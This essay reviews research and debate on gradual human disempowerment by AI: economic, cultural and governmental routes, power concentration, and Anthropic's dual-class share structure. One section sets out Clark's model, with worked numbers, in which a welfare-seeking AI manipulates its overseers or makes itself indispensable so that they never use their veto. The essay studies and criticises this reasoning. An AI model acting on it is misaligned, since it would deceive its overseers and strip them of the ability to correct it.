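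Three routes remain in which nobody seeks power and nobody decides to give it up for good: cultural drift, costly shutdown, and the competitive trap. The competitive trap is the most convincing. People who depend on an obedient AI too much to switch it off still have some power, because they can tell it to do something different. The competitive trap can discourage even that, because an organisation may lose ground whenever people make it serve them better but work more slowly. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson accepts that people could lose power without AI seeking it, but he thinks such paths still rely on misaligned AI. The competitive trap is the best reply to him of the three, provided that overruling an AI really does put an organisation at a serious disadvantage.

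A commenter on the draft questioned how much control there is to lose. Even today, a large majority of citizens in a liberal democracy can't reliably make a company switch off a data centre, let alone quickly.

### Short-sighted policy

Subramanyam Sahoo's *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* also tries to measure how fast officials would lose the ability to govern. Outrage keeps drawing money and staff from prevention to visible emergencies, so prevention specialists leave. The values developers built into the AI systems then stay in force because nobody has the skill to contest them.

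Sahoo models human decision-making capacity, C, from one year to the next:

C(next year) = C(this year) × (1 − δD − α)

D is the share of decisions that officials delegate to AI, and δ is the yearly loss of capacity (C) that delegation causes. α is a further loss that applies only in years when officials don't use their capacity. D rises as C falls, which makes C fall faster. Sahoo sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09, drawing on research into outsourcing and the loss of unused skills. Under full delegation and disuse, capacity falls by 17% a year, leaving about 6% after fifteen years. Sahoo puts the point of no return at 15 to 20 years with these values, and at 8 to 50 years with others. Standard safeguards, such as formal channels for challenging AI decisions, delay that point but don't prevent it.

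These results are weaker evidence about governments than they seem, because no term in the equation lets capacity grow. The model leaves out hiring, training and reform, so capacity declines under every setting. Sahoo's historical check is weak too. Sahoo reports that American federal spending on prevention, adjusted for inflation, fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and did not recover with the economy. But Sahoo also gives the 2024 figure as about 52% of all federal spending, which would put the entire budget below $180 billion when it is actually several trillion.

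The model also reveals little about intent, because it treats the supply of outrage as given. Sahoo acknowledges that people in real politics provoke outrage strategically. An official who chases headlines may mean no harm, but someone who stirs up anger for money or votes has a motive and could stop. The model shows how a decline could happen without malice, but it is not evidence that a real one would.

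### A benevolent AI without competitors

In *The Veto Variable* (2026), Aaron Kingsley Clark makes an argument that doesn't depend on competition. He considers a single AI whose makers have correctly given it the goal of human welfare. Its overseers can override it at any time, and may do so for poor reasons, such as political pressure or fear of liability. This creates a standing expected loss to the AI's goal of d = vL, where v is the probability of an override and L is the expected loss if one happens. If v is 10% and L is 50 points out of 100, d is 5 points.

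Killing people would defeat the AI's goal. But the AI could make itself indispensable, or influence its overseers' beliefs, so that they never want to use their veto. If only a thousand people oversee an AI that serves eight billion, the harm to them hardly changes total welfare when everyone counts equally.

Clark gives the net gain from such a strategy, compared with simply accepting oversight, as

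R = qΔ − c − p(d′ − d)

Here q is the chance that the strategy works, Δ is the part of the standing cost it saves, and c is the effort it takes. The last term is the risk of being caught, where p is the chance of provoking an override that would not otherwise have happened and d′ is the expected loss if that happens. Suppose influencing the overseers has a 50% chance of saving 3 points, takes 0.5 points of effort, and loses 60 points if it provokes an override. If the chance of provoking one is 1%, R is 0.45 and the AI does better to influence the overseers. If the chance is 3%, R is −0.65 and it does better to accept oversight.

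When influencing people helps the AI achieve its goal, they keep a veto that they will never effectively use. Kulveit and his co-authors expect much the same result from competition among many systems, whereas Clark derives it from one AI pursuing a good goal. Clark's argument fails if the AI expects its overseers to catch its mistakes, because it then has a reason to keep their veto working. It also fails if the AI's goal forbids manipulation outright, or counts being subject to unaccountable power as a harm to everyone. Clark claims to have shown only the direction of the incentive, not its strength.

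Whether this AI is culpable depends on what blame requires. Clark assumes only that it pursues a goal competently, not that it is conscious or malicious. If blame requires an ability to understand moral reasons and act on them, competence alone doesn't make the AI culpable. If the AI does have that ability, misleading its overseers for humanity's good is paternalism, and people who do that usually deserve some blame. On either view, the AI identifies the people who could stop it and works to prevent them from doing so.

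Clark's case therefore shows that disempowerment can happen without ill will, but it still involves intention. The case also doesn't fit the assumption that AI is intent-aligned, because no regulator wants an AI to manipulate them. Roger could reasonably count it as a failure of baseline alignment, which he already considers dangerous.

### Kulveit's complaint about his critics

After a year and a half of conversations about gradual disempowerment, Kulveit wrote a personal essay on how people avoid the argument. He calls one habit a shell game, because people keep moving the hard part of the problem somewhere else. When he explains that automation could take away people's economic power, they answer that the state will redistribute wealth. When he explains why the state might stop looking after people, they turn to culture and democratic institutions, and when he raises doubts about culture,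 they go back to economics or government. Each answer is reasonable on its own, but each relies on an institution that is losing its need for people.

People also tend to treat the argument as a familiar one, such as Christiano's older story about influence-seeking patterns in AI. Kulveit saw a little of this in the top comment on the paper's LessWrong post. He also objects to leaving the problem to future aligned AI, because a company or government will probably have built that AI and it may not represent any individual. Even the leaders of those institutions may end up serving them rather than directing them.

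The shell-game charge is fair against anyone who passes each problem on to the next institution, but it doesn't fit Roger well. His argument rests largely on the same condition in every domain, baseline alignment, so critics can challenge that condition directly.

Kulveit may be right that people resist his argument because they hear a familiar story, but that doesn't supply a missing step in it. If gradual disempowerment resembles Critch's production web, Christiano's question about how the shareholders lose out also applies to it. Roger asked that question again four years later.

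Critch comes closer to giving Roger the concrete case he asked for. In his story, the directors have an honest AI but still give up some control of the company by cancelling their check-ins, for a reason many executives would recognise. But Critch still doesn't explain why the directors fail to get the company's profits when they later ask an obedient AI for them.

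## The view that power can concentrate without a plot

Davidson finds the gradual disempowerment argument much more convincing if it applies to most people rather than to everyone. In the route he accepts, elites let markets, competition and cultural change run their course. He says in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that this is not just "another version of powergrabs". The outcome would be similar to a coup's, but nobody has to seek power explicitly or illegitimately. He therefore accepts that some humans keep power, but rejects the claim that the process runs only because someone chooses to sideline others.

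Davidson argues that if human work loses its value, people stop earning wages, but somebody still owns the machines, land and shares. As long as AI systems own nothing, all income goes to human owners. Even if AI systems earned wages, he thinks these might fall to subsistence level, because people could quickly build more computing power, and governments could tax whatever remained. Humanity's share of income therefore need not fall, although far fewer people would receive it.

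People can be shut out of owning AI companies without the owners intending it. In the discussion below Davidson's notes, a participant arguing the paper's side pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, even with an AI adviser. He suggested that this was mostly an unintended result of consumer protection laws and of regulation that discourages companies from going public. If so, rules meant to protect small savers helped keep the gains from AI among people who were already rich.

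Davidson also suggests that a government could prevent this concentration by taxing AI, giving everyone a sum of money, and requiring them by law to invest it and spend only the interest. People would then have a lasting income that didn't depend on a new round of redistribution every year. So on his account, power could concentrate without anyone trying to make that happen, but preventing it would require a government to act. He still worries more about AI-enabled coups, because they would leave power in even fewer hands.

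### The intelligence curse

Davidson compares this route to the intelligence curse, an argument by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine. They adapted the name from the resource curse, the tendency of some states that rely on oil or mineral revenue to neglect their citizens. *The Intelligence Curse* argues that governments and companies will have a similar incentive to neglect people once they have artificial general intelligence, which Drago and Laine define as AI able to automate most or all human labour.

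This is the loss of implicit alignment, applied to spending. A government that pays for schools now gets some of the money back in taxes, because educated people earn more. Similarly, company salaries let people buy what other companies sell. When AI does the work, spending on education, jobs and support for the unemployed no longer brings this return. Drago and Laine expect powerful actors to stop spending on these things, which would leave ordinary people unable to support themselves.

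Drago and Laine predict "pyramid replacement" within companies, which starts with a freeze on entry-level hiring and moves upward through waves of layoffs. The managers who approve the freeze may lose their own jobs a few years later, so it would be odd to call this a plot by managers. Drago and Laine also fear that existing power structures would become permanent. A talented person without capital can rise today because somebody will pay for that talent, but nobody would if AI were better and cheaper.

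This can happen without ill will. A finance minister might move money from universities to data centres because the data centres will pay for hospitals. Losing an incentive to look after people is different from deciding to neglect them. Drago said on the Limitless Podcast that governments and companies would not necessarily stop caring about people. They would have lost a strong economic reason to care, and other reasons would have to take its place.

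Hadshar, who wrote *Extreme power concentration*, discussed some of those other reasons with 80,000 Hours. Qureshi, the interviewer, pointed out that retired and unemployed people in rich democracies can vote even though they produce little. Hadshar agreed that ideals matter, but she didn't want to rely on them. Only a minority of the world's people live in democracies, and rich countries let people in poor countries starve although preventing it would cost relatively little.

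She expects governments to redistribute some of the wealth from AI. But unlike workers, who can strike, people who live on state payments have nothing to withhold, so they could be comfortable and still have no way to make a government listen. People might therefore lose as much power under a kind government as under a callous one, at least until the government gave them some other form of leverage.

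### Three routes that feed one another

*Extreme power concentration* describes three ways a handful of people could come to make all the important decisions about the future: deliberate power grabs, runaway wealth, and the erosion of people's ability to understand events and coordinate, which Hadshar calls epistemic interference.

A power grab needs a culprit by definition. Wealth can concentrate without one, as the intelligence curse suggests, but some versions of the economic route involve a lot of planning. For example, a company with a monopoly on the best AI might grow faster than the rest of the world until it held more than 99% of all resources. Hadshar thinks this would probably take a well-coordinated effort. The first company or country to reach the resources of space might also be able to keep them indefinitely, whatever its reasons for going there.

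Epistemic interference ranges from accidental to deliberate. Technology might change too fast for people to follow, or competition might reward better weapons and faster research before it rewards tools for making sense of the world. In other cases, rich organisations deceive no one but understand more than everyone else because they have the best models and the most data. At the deliberate end, powerful people spread propaganda or use AI to lobby each legislator individually. Bias in AI advisers could be deliberate or accidental, and it misleads the people who rely on them whether a company trained its AI to favour the company or nobody checked if the training had that effect.

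Each route makes the others easier. Someone who seizes a leading company or a government can use it to gather wealth and control information. Great wealth buys political influence, which helps its owner prepare a power grab. And when most people can't tell what is happening, they can't organise against a power grab or the concentration of wealth. A process that nobody planned can therefore create an opportunity for a plotter. Hadshar suspects that many power grabs would come at the end of a long and messy process, after the world had changed a great deal. Stopping the last plotter would still matter, but it would not restore the influence ordinary people had lost earlier.

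In her example of how this could look in the United States, elections continue, but small groups within the parties pick the candidates with the help of biased AI from big technology companies, so the candidates tend to approve of what those companies do. Nobody has a job, and whoever promises the best state payments wins. Voters are content because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment, and shapes what people believe. The oligarchs know what they are doing, but the scenario doesn't require anyone to abolish the vote.

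Qureshi objected that almost nobody wants this, including many people who are powerful today and would lose out. Hadshar gave several reasons why they might not prevent it. War, unemployment and arguments about AI rights could distract them. They might not know who had the best models or what deals the leading companies were making, and they might mistake a permanent loss of power for ordinary corruption. Some might accept the loss because anyone with capital could become very rich.

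Hadshar's account is compatible with Greenblatt's argument that self-interest would protect the powerful, which requires only that some of them keep their power. If a few owners foresee the threat and the rest are distracted or bought off, the few can keep their position while the others lose theirs. Self-interest would then prevent total disempowerment but concentrate power further.

Hadshar and Davidson agree that all three routes matter, but she gives more weight than he does to wealth and to people's understanding of events. Her profile was originally about AI-enabled coups. She broadened it partly because she had come to care more about the other dynamics, and partly because she thought people would be less likely to fight over a duller title. But when Qureshi said she was more worried about powerful people deliberately trying to concentrate power, Hadshar replied that this was "probably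 the world that we're going to end up in". Her view is compatible with a weak form of B, in which some people choose to sideline others, but she rejects the claim that concentration depends on them.

### Where a power grab begins

Duvenaud, replying to Greenblatt, asked whether founding a company or a political party is a power grab, and thought that slow change made the question harder. A sudden seizure is easy to recognise because the plotters could have chosen not to act. But when a company takes twenty years to dominate an industry, a nervous competitor might also have taken almost every step it took.

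He imagined a government that deploys a slightly superhuman AI for its own use. Some officials want the AI's constitution (its governing instructions) to put world peace first, and others want it to favour domestic interests. The AI ends up with a muddle of both. Factions then compete to edit the instructions until the AI is devoted to the growth of some particular power structure, and everyone else is permanently marginalised. Perhaps none of the factions intended that result, although each was seeking more influence.

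*Extreme power concentration* includes a fictional case in which people clearly take control, and do so more deliberately, but it is no easier to say when. Executives at two AI companies supply the systems that draft and evaluate policy for a council overseeing all American AI development. By 2035 they could take over the council by force, but they don't need to, because their AI has nudged thousands of decisions toward what they prefer.

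Several tests might distinguish a power grab from ordinary ambition: whether the act was illegal, whether it involved deception, what the person intended, and whether anyone can reverse it. These tests can give different results, as a real case that is both lawful and public shows.

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on October 26, 2026. Fortune described the voting structure that month in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders have 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else through a single share held by their holding company, so public shareholders have almost no control. Each co-founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing that vote. The co-founders'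 control ends once the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days.

Anthropic's founders had split the company fairly evenly, so each owned a modest part of it. Without special voting rights, they would have had only a limited say once public shareholders arrived, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, which appeared before the filing. Such rights are common in technology companies, and Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Evan Spiegel at Snap both have them.

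This arrangement is not a power grab if a power grab has to be illegal. But that definition would also exclude a ruling party's use of its majority to abolish term limits, along with nearly everything in Davidson's account of how elites could end up with all the power. Legitimacy is a broader standard and harder to apply. Investors consent to the arrangement when they buy the shares. People who never buy shares have no vote, even though Anthropic's AI might affect their jobs or politics. They would have no vote in an ordinary company either, so moving power from the founders to investors would not make the company answerable to the public.

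Testing for deception gives the same result as testing for illegality, because buyers can read the terms before they pay. The deception test works well for detecting secret loyalties in AI systems, but it is much less useful when power concentrates openly and most people don't object.

The founders' intent is harder to judge. They must want control, because a share with 50.1% of the vote gives them that. But they might want it to protect the company's mission from investors who care only about growth, because they enjoy power, or for both reasons. Their pledge to give away equity suggests that personal wealth isn't the main motive. It is weaker evidence about their attitude to power, since they keep the vote when they give the equity away. This is a practical example of Duvenaud's difficulty, because a founder could sign the same document out of fear of outside pressure or love of being in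 charge.

The arrangement is reversible on paper. The founders' control ends under a certain condition, and the trust's power has no end date but can be amended. Fortune (2026) reported in June, before the public filing, that a supermajority of investors could end the trust arrangement. If that term survived and the founders' special share counts towards the supermajority, investors couldn't end the arrangement without the founders' agreement. But irreversibility is a measure of how serious a loss of control is, and a well-meant emergency handover to AI could be as permanent as a coup.

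The tests give different results because illegality and deception concern the method, intent concerns the person, and irreversibility concerns the result. None of them measures scale, which may matter most in this case. At the time of the filing, the founders' vote gave them control of one of several competing companies. If Anthropic's AI later did a large part of the world's work, the same vote would decide far more, even if the founders had set out to control only the company and had done nothing further to gain power.

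### Why power-seekers succeed

*Human Empowerment in an AI Society*, an essay posted on LessWrong in July 2026, proposes asking how and why greedy people succeed in grabbing power, rather than dwelling on the fact that such people exist. This makes the problem one of system design. Every society has ambitious people, so ambition alone can't explain why they take over one country and fail in another.

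In the essay's discussion of armies, for example, an authoritarian ruler who automates the army no longer has to fear a revolt by soldiers or the public. The ruler's character could be the same as before, but the ruler could now do things that used to be too dangerous.

Ordinary self-interest can have a similar effect. Homeowners benefit when house prices rise, and therefore when nobody builds new houses. The author thinks this has plausibly contributed to the housing crisis, though the homeowners may only be protecting their savings. Likewise, each decision to give an AI system more responsibility may make sense on its own, even if together they are hard to undo. The author concludes that escape "requires better coordination, not better morals" when anyone who holds back loses out to competitors.

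This approach also makes the Anthropic case easier to discuss, because nobody has to settle what the founders feel about power. The useful questions are who can replace the people in charge, on what grounds, and whether that would still work if the company became much more powerful. One model the essay recommends is steward-ownership, in which the people running a company can't sell control of it or take out profits at will, and investors receive compensation without direct control. Anthropic's structure is different but also separates investment from control. The author acknowledges not having independently checked the reported benefits of steward-ownership, and says the essay's overall framework rests largely on intuition.

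The choice of question affects what people do about the problem. In her interview, Hadshar said that auditing AI models for secret loyalties would help to prevent a military coup but would do little about gradual disempowerment. Openness about what AI companies are doing and better tools for understanding events would help with both. She would prioritise measures like these while it remains unclear which route is most dangerous. Some defences against plotters also create other risks. Government oversight of AI companies, for instance, might make a coup by a company less likely but an abuse of power by the government more likely.

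But people design systems, and some of those people want power. *Extreme power concentration* warns that power-seekers in positions of authority might remove safeguards that others put in place. If a president abolishes the office that audits military AI and then uses that AI to stay in power, the system's design made this possible by giving one person the authority to abolish the office. But the president still chose to use that authority, and another president might not have.

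## Whether the people formally in charge would keep real control

Claim A, that some humans would keep power, depends on whether owning things and holding office would still give people power once AI does the work. Formal control is the legal right to decide, and real control is the ability to change what happens. The two usually go together, but a minister whose officials ignore him has formal control and little real control.

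### Who would receive the income

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that as long as AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the humans who own the machines, and that competition would push any wages AI did earn down to running costs. Suppose the computing power for one AI worker costs $1 an hour and its work sells for $3. People will start more copies until the price of the work falls to barely above $1. Each AI worker would then need nearly everything it earned to pay for its computing power. People would still have nearly all the spare money, so businesses would still produce what people wanted.

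A participant arguing the paper's side replied that, by this reasoning, no company could ever grow, because competition would always push its revenue down to its expenses. In practice some companies earn more than they spend, reinvest the difference and gain lasting advantages from their size. Davidson agreed that AI wages probably wouldn't fall all the way to running costs, but he expected them to come close.

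The same participant suggested that AI-run businesses could blur the line between investing and consuming. A company might build far more data centres than its owners have any use for and record the cost as investment, which would also make the spending hard to tax. Davidson found this interesting and saw that it would be a problem even if AI systems earned nothing, because the owners would have a claim on all the income while the companies spent much of it on things the owners never wanted.

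AI systems can't own property under present law, though some people, such as Guive Assadi, want to change that (Filan, 2026). Davidson doesn't see why competition would force the change, since an owner can let AI make as much money as possible without ever checking on it and still keep the proceeds.

### When the fastest growth happens elsewhere

Owners can receive everything due to them and still fall behind as the economy grows. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Beren, 2024), which Kulveit and his co-authors cite, Beren Millidge argues that economic revolutions change what counts as capital. Before the Industrial Revolution, capital was mostly farmland, and afterwards it was increasingly factories and railways. Most of the growth came from new firms, and many industrialists started with a small loan and reinvested their own profits, so they had little need for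 aristocrats' money. An investor who bought a share of every established business would have missed most of that growth.

An example with invented numbers shows how fast this can happen. Total wealth starts at 100. Old owners hold 95, which grows by 10% a year. New firms that are closed to them hold the other 5, which grows by 30% a year.

| Year | Old owners' wealth | New firms' wealth | Old owners' share |
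|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 5 | 95% |
| 10 | 246 | 69 | 78% |
| 20 | 639 | 950 | 40% |
| 30 | 1,658 | 13,100 | 11% |

After 20 years the old owners are nearly seven times richer than at the start, but they hold only about 40% of total wealth. This result depends on the new firms staying closed and keeping up their growth. If they opened to everyone in year 10 and all investments then earned the same return, the old owners' share would stay at 78%.

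Most people can't buy shares in some of the fastest-growing firms. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on inequality after full automation, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel report that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% by 2025. They expect the trend to continue, because small investors find it hard to judge a firm whose value lies in secret technology. Tax law can add to the trend. *Private Capital Markets and Inequality* (2025) found that after America expanded a tax break for investors in small companies, eligible companies became 3.5 percentage points more likely to stay private. People can still invest in some private firms indirectly, by buying shares in public companies such as Microsoft that own parts of them. Anthropic has also filed to sell shares to the public, although people who buy them will have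 missed its early growth.

Claim A depends on who owns the new firms, which the example leaves out. If their founders and early investors own them, that group's share of the world's wealth has risen from 5% to about 60% in 20 years, and power may have become much more concentrated. Davidson made this point when the participant raised closed firms as an objection. The rules that keep most people out would also keep out most AI systems, so the winners would be the humans with legal access and good AI advice.

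Trammell and Patel think that even this turnover among the rich would end. Newcomers have often become rich by founding a firm and keeping a large share of it. If the founder were an AI system that somebody already owned, the gains would go to its owner. Trammell and Patel expect nearly everything to end up with those who were richest at the start, saved the most and invested for long-run growth. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay that its author later reworked for *The Intelligence Curse*, similarly predicts that AI will entrench existing powers. Beren disagrees with both about whether old fortunes would last.

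Beren also argues that no human would own the new wealth. Suppose a landlord lets a site to an AI-run business for 100 a year, thinking it will make a decent warehouse, and the business makes 300 there. The business keeps the other 200 because the landlord didn't know what the site was worth. Feudal landlords could charge tenant farmers almost everything they produced, since everyone knew roughly what a field yielded, but they couldn't judge the value of a factory site as easily. Beren expects AI systems to build up their own capital from many such mistakes.

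He adds that if even 1% of new wealth goes to newcomers in each round of growth, the original owners' share shrinks towards zero. This is true, but how fast it shrinks depends heavily on how much goes to newcomers. If owners capture 99% of the new wealth their holdings generate, the economy has to double about 138 times before their share halves, which is far more growth than the Earth could support. If they capture only 50%, their share falls to about 6% after ten doublings. Beren thinks the real figure for established owners is probably below 50%.

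Either way, the leak reaches AI only if the AI-run business can keep what it earns. If a person owns the business, the 200 goes to that person. Beren assumes there will be AI agents independent of any human owner, but he sees little direct economic incentive to build them. He expects them to come from mistakes, hostile people or a gradual increase in autonomy. His essay is therefore a good argument against assuming that today's rich will keep their position, but it gives much weaker support to the idea that nobody will own the machines.

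### The landowners who missed industry

Duvenaud used the same history in his interview with Wiblin. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and mostly knew the entrepreneurs. They could see what was happening, yet they gained little of the new wealth. As far as Duvenaud understands, they even became slightly poorer in absolute terms while the country grew much richer.

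Readers commenting on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* on LessWrong disputed how badly the aristocrats fared. One pointed out that the heirs of Europe's nobility are still very rich on average. Another answered that this counts only the survivors, and asked about the French royal family and China's Qing dynasty. A third thought it misleading to look only at Britain's few titled families, because Europe had some three or four million nobles in the eighteenth century, or about 2% of its population. Some aristocrats also became industrialists. One commenter wanted figures on how many had prospered, declined or changed occupation, but nobody supplied them.

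Even if most of the landowners declined, the wealth they missed went to mill owners, railway investors and, eventually, workers. Their case shows that a ruling class can hold every advantage and still lose its position. But other people gained the control they lost, so humans as a whole did not lose it. For that to happen, AI would have to take the industrialists' place as owner, or at least as decision-maker.

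One commenter argued that the comparison with aristocrats might fail if AI were reliably aligned and no more expensive than the alternative. If aristocrats had held some percentage of the capital in 1800, and the same percentage of industrialists and workers had been wholly devoted to making them richer, the aristocrats would probably have kept most of their share. They would no longer have suffered from ignorance of industry or from managers with their own interests.

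### Property that depends on the state

A share certificate is worth something only because courts and police will enforce it. In the discussion of Davidson's notes, Kulveit argued that people in Britain and the United States overestimate how stable property rights are. He added that living on investments or redistributed taxes would make everyone depend more on the state. Davidson asked why, since property already depends completely on the state. The participant arguing Kulveit's side answered that a worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses their pension may starve.

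*Gradual Disempowerment* describes how redistribution might make this worse. A government funded by the output of AI no longer depends on its citizens. If it also pays them an income to replace their lost wages, they come to depend on it, which gives it new power over them.

Trammell and Patel are more hopeful. They think redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts, because governments will no longer have to let people keep large rewards to encourage work. They also point out that people who aren't needed for production can still have power if they can do enough damage. They would like to find a way to spread this kind of power widely, giving people enough to have a say in the laws but not enough to destroy the world. They compare this to people going to the gym once their work is no longer physical. The ability to do damage is an uncomfortable basis for citizenship, and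 they admit that a robotic army could make revolts much easier to suppress.

Kulveit has since complained more generally, in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, that economists who write about the future of AI often change a few numbers and leave the structure of society as it is. For example, a forecast of who will own the world in 2100 assumes that somebody will enforce the ownership. But if a government stopped protecting most people's property, somebody would presumably have given the order or benefited from it. Small investors would lose everything while the people who ran the state gained. That would be power concentration, and it would become total disempowerment only if nobody was really running the state.

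### Income in the owner's name

Kulveit's example of ownership without control is His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, Britain's tax authority. He traces its predecessors back to about the thirteenth century, when the king had a large say in customs duties and could spend the proceeds. Today officials still collect the money in the king's name, but he doesn't decide the rates or how the government spends it.

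The owners of an AI economy might also lose real control of it. Beren observes that investors already have little control over the companies they own, because managers know and care more about any particular company than someone with shares in hundreds. He thinks that in practice ownership mostly protects investors from the worst abuses. He expects the gap between managers and owners to widen when the managers are AI systems that work faster than people and understand industries that people don't. Owners could therefore lose real control well before they lose legal ownership. Duvenaud finds it frightening to imagine being the "useless head of state of this giant machine economy".

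One weakness in the comparison with the king is that investors can still decide how to spend their money. The king can't spend the revenue because Parliament, which is made up of people, took over that right. An investor who doesn't understand a company can still sell the shares and buy a house. The investor has lost control of how the company operates but still controls what the income is for, which is the kind of control Greenblatt thought mattered. For investors to end up like the king, someone else would have to gain the right to direct their money, or the managers would have to stop paying it out.

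### Leaders as servants of their institutions

Kulveit thinks Davidson's picture of a few dozen people in control is "really not how the world works", because the person nominally in charge is often more a servant of the institution than its master. A president who tried to abandon the country's interests would meet resistance from officials, courts and voters, and a chief executive who stopped pursuing growth might soon be replaced.

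Kulveit expects institutions to build AI systems that serve the institution. In the discussion, he said that the American government's AI might serve the government and the state in general, in which case officials would end up approving whatever it proposed. Alternatively, it might serve a particular person, such as the president, which would turn a republic into a personal dictatorship. He expects both the state and its citizens to fight that outcome.

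The way companies already train AI gives this some support. A commenter under *On Owning Galaxies*, a LessWrong post on property after advanced AI, described current systems as following their developer's written specification in the spirit the company intended. That specification doesn't simply tell the AI to obey the chief executive. The head of an AI company may therefore have less personal control over its AI than the title suggests.

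Davidson asked what would make government AI loyal to the state rather than to the people in office, and why those people wouldn't notice and change its goals. Greenblatt's argument from self-interest raises the same doubt. Davidson also asked why an AI that did serve the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal purposes, which include protecting its people.

Kulveit had imagined this kind of difficulty in an earlier exchange with Greenblatt. Someone asks a wise and helpful AI whether humanity is gradually losing power. The AI says that it is, and that the remedy is a massive reform of government. But it can't help with anything that might destabilise the government, because that would be illegal and overseers loyal to the government are watching. It offers mental health advice instead. An ordinary citizen could easily end up in this position. The scenario is less plausible for a president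 and legislature acting together, since they can change the law that the AI obeys.

Kulveit's two options also leave out a common arrangement. Civil servants today carry out a president's lawful orders, under laws that a legislature can amend and a court can interpret, rather than serving the president's every wish or an abstract state. AI officials could work the same way. No single person would then control the state, but people would keep real control as long as some group of them could understand the AI's instructions, change them and see the change take effect.

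Designers who want to prevent coups have to take the risk that worries Kulveit, which is that people in office lose real control. An AI army that refuses a president's illegal orders is safer than one that obeys him personally because it limits what he can do. That limit protects people's power as long as the legislature can later revise the army's instructions. If nobody can revise them, because the rules have grown too complicated or the process no longer works, office-holders keep only their titles. Kulveit has shown how this could arise, but he hasn't shown why legislators would let their own power to amend the rules lapse.

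### How kings lost their power

Kulveit's other British example is the crown. The government does a great deal in the king's name, which shows that formal power can outlast real power. Duvenaud also wonders how a king who once owned everything became a figurehead with very little freedom to act.

A commenter on Davidson's notes objected that British monarchs did not lose their power quietly. Charles I defied Parliament, lost a civil war and was executed in 1649. His son regained the throne only by accepting more limits. James II defied Parliament again and lost his crown to a successor who gave up most of the royal powers. In France, revolutionaries beheaded Louis XVI. After that, the commenter suggested, British kings gave up their remaining powers when Parliament asked because they wanted to keep their property and their lives. The equivalent for AI would be systems that conquered some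 countries and then accepted the surrender of the rest, which looks much more like a traditional AI takeover than gradual disempowerment.

This is a good objection to using the crown as a model of painless decline. It doesn't refute Kulveit's narrower point that a title doesn't prove power, since the king still signs laws he can't refuse in practice. Another commenter added that medieval kings were never as powerful as they claimed. They needed the support of the great landowners, who valued the royal court as a place to settle disputes. When kings later tried to make their real power match their formal power, people lost their old reason to put up with them.

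In all these accounts, nobles, parliaments or voters took the power that kings lost. If AI officials took power from presidents as ministers took it from kings, they could do so without killing the president, but we would still need to explain why the president, the legislature and the courts all failed to correct the officials while they still could. One possible explanation is that the AI officials used force, in which case the cause would be misaligned AI. Another is that the people in charge came to agree that AI should decide.

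### Who shapes what people want

The commenter who listed the executions thought persuasion had played a smaller part in the kings' decline. Most of the best writers were commoners, and some of the kings and aristocrats who read them became sincerely convinced that the people deserved more power. AI that produced the most engaging books, films and arguments might persuade humans in a similar way. Owners could then keep all their money but freely choose to spend it on projects that serve AI.

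Davidson thinks consumers would prevent this, because they would still have most of the money and strong instincts against dying. He expects some people to fall for AI content that exploits their weaknesses, as he thinks already happens on TikTok. But he expects others to see these people do badly and lose status, and to copy those who choose more wisely and do well.

Kulveit replies that this treats people's preferences as fixed, when culture largely creates them: "culture is what the consumers are made of". He gives the example of anonymous Twitter accounts run from India and Pakistan, which often influence right-wing discussion there. Their owners live mainly on what they earn from posts. Kulveit thinks these accounts affect what Elon Musk believes, which would mean that being more than ten million times richer than their owners doesn't protect him from their influence.

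Davidson answered that humans would own the AI systems that produced the culture, so they would still control what shaped their preferences. He also argued that competition between people would still work against harmful ideas, since ideas that were bad for Musk had generally reduced his influence. An obsession that kept Musk on his phone all day, for example, would not spread among successful people.

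The first answer is weaker. As the participant on Kulveit's side pointed out, people already produce clickbait because it pays. The shareholders of a company that makes addictive videos control the company, but they don't choose what a population comes to believe, and they watch videos themselves. Thousands of owners could each control their own AI while the culture changed in ways none of them had planned.

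The second answer depends on the harmful idea. An idea that makes its believers poor or idle will probably lose them influence, but someone who believes that AI deserves to inherit the world can still invest well, run a profitable company and leave it to the machines. Davidson considered a story like this and thought it didn't explain well why everyone would give up their wealth. He doubted that culture would change so much so quickly, partly because cultures often change as older generations die, and people may live much longer in future. His opponent replied that old people usually lose their influence well before they die, as they leave work and lose touch, and that the same might happen to almost everyone.

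The commenter who compared AI with the French Enlightenment was cautiously hopeful about persuasion. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire because he was far wittier than any writer who flattered the aristocracy. AI would make witty writing easy to produce. Even if people who favoured human control paid for only 1% of AI-made content, it might be about as entertaining as the other 99%, and readers might prefer the side that took their interests seriously. This assumes that people have limited attention, so extra spending soon brings little extra influence. If much larger budgets kept making persuasion much better, 1% wouldn't be enough.

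The commenter also thought Voltaire succeeded partly because he was right, and hoped that AI would persuade people to give up power only if that was the right choice. An aristocrat persuaded by the arguments for parliamentary government still controlled his own mind, unless his servants had hidden every opposing book. People could buy the same things or vote the same way in either case, so spending and election results wouldn't show which had happened. To keep real control, owners would need to be able to hear the best case against what they had come to want, from AI with no stake in the answer, and they would have to care enough to ask for it.

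## Whether competition leaves anyone a real choice

A board that has people check its AI's decisions may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, and a minister who does the same may lose office to someone who promises faster results. Both are free to refuse to delegate. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes people "voluntarily" granting AI more and more power, even after developers have aligned it with its users.

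This is accurate in that nobody forces the board to sign. But the strong form of claim B requires that a different choice would have stopped the process, and that depends largely on what happens to a company that refuses. Its directors have a real alternative if the company would only grow a little more slowly, but if it would go bankrupt, they can only decide whether their own company takes part.

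### Two groups, one with humans in charge

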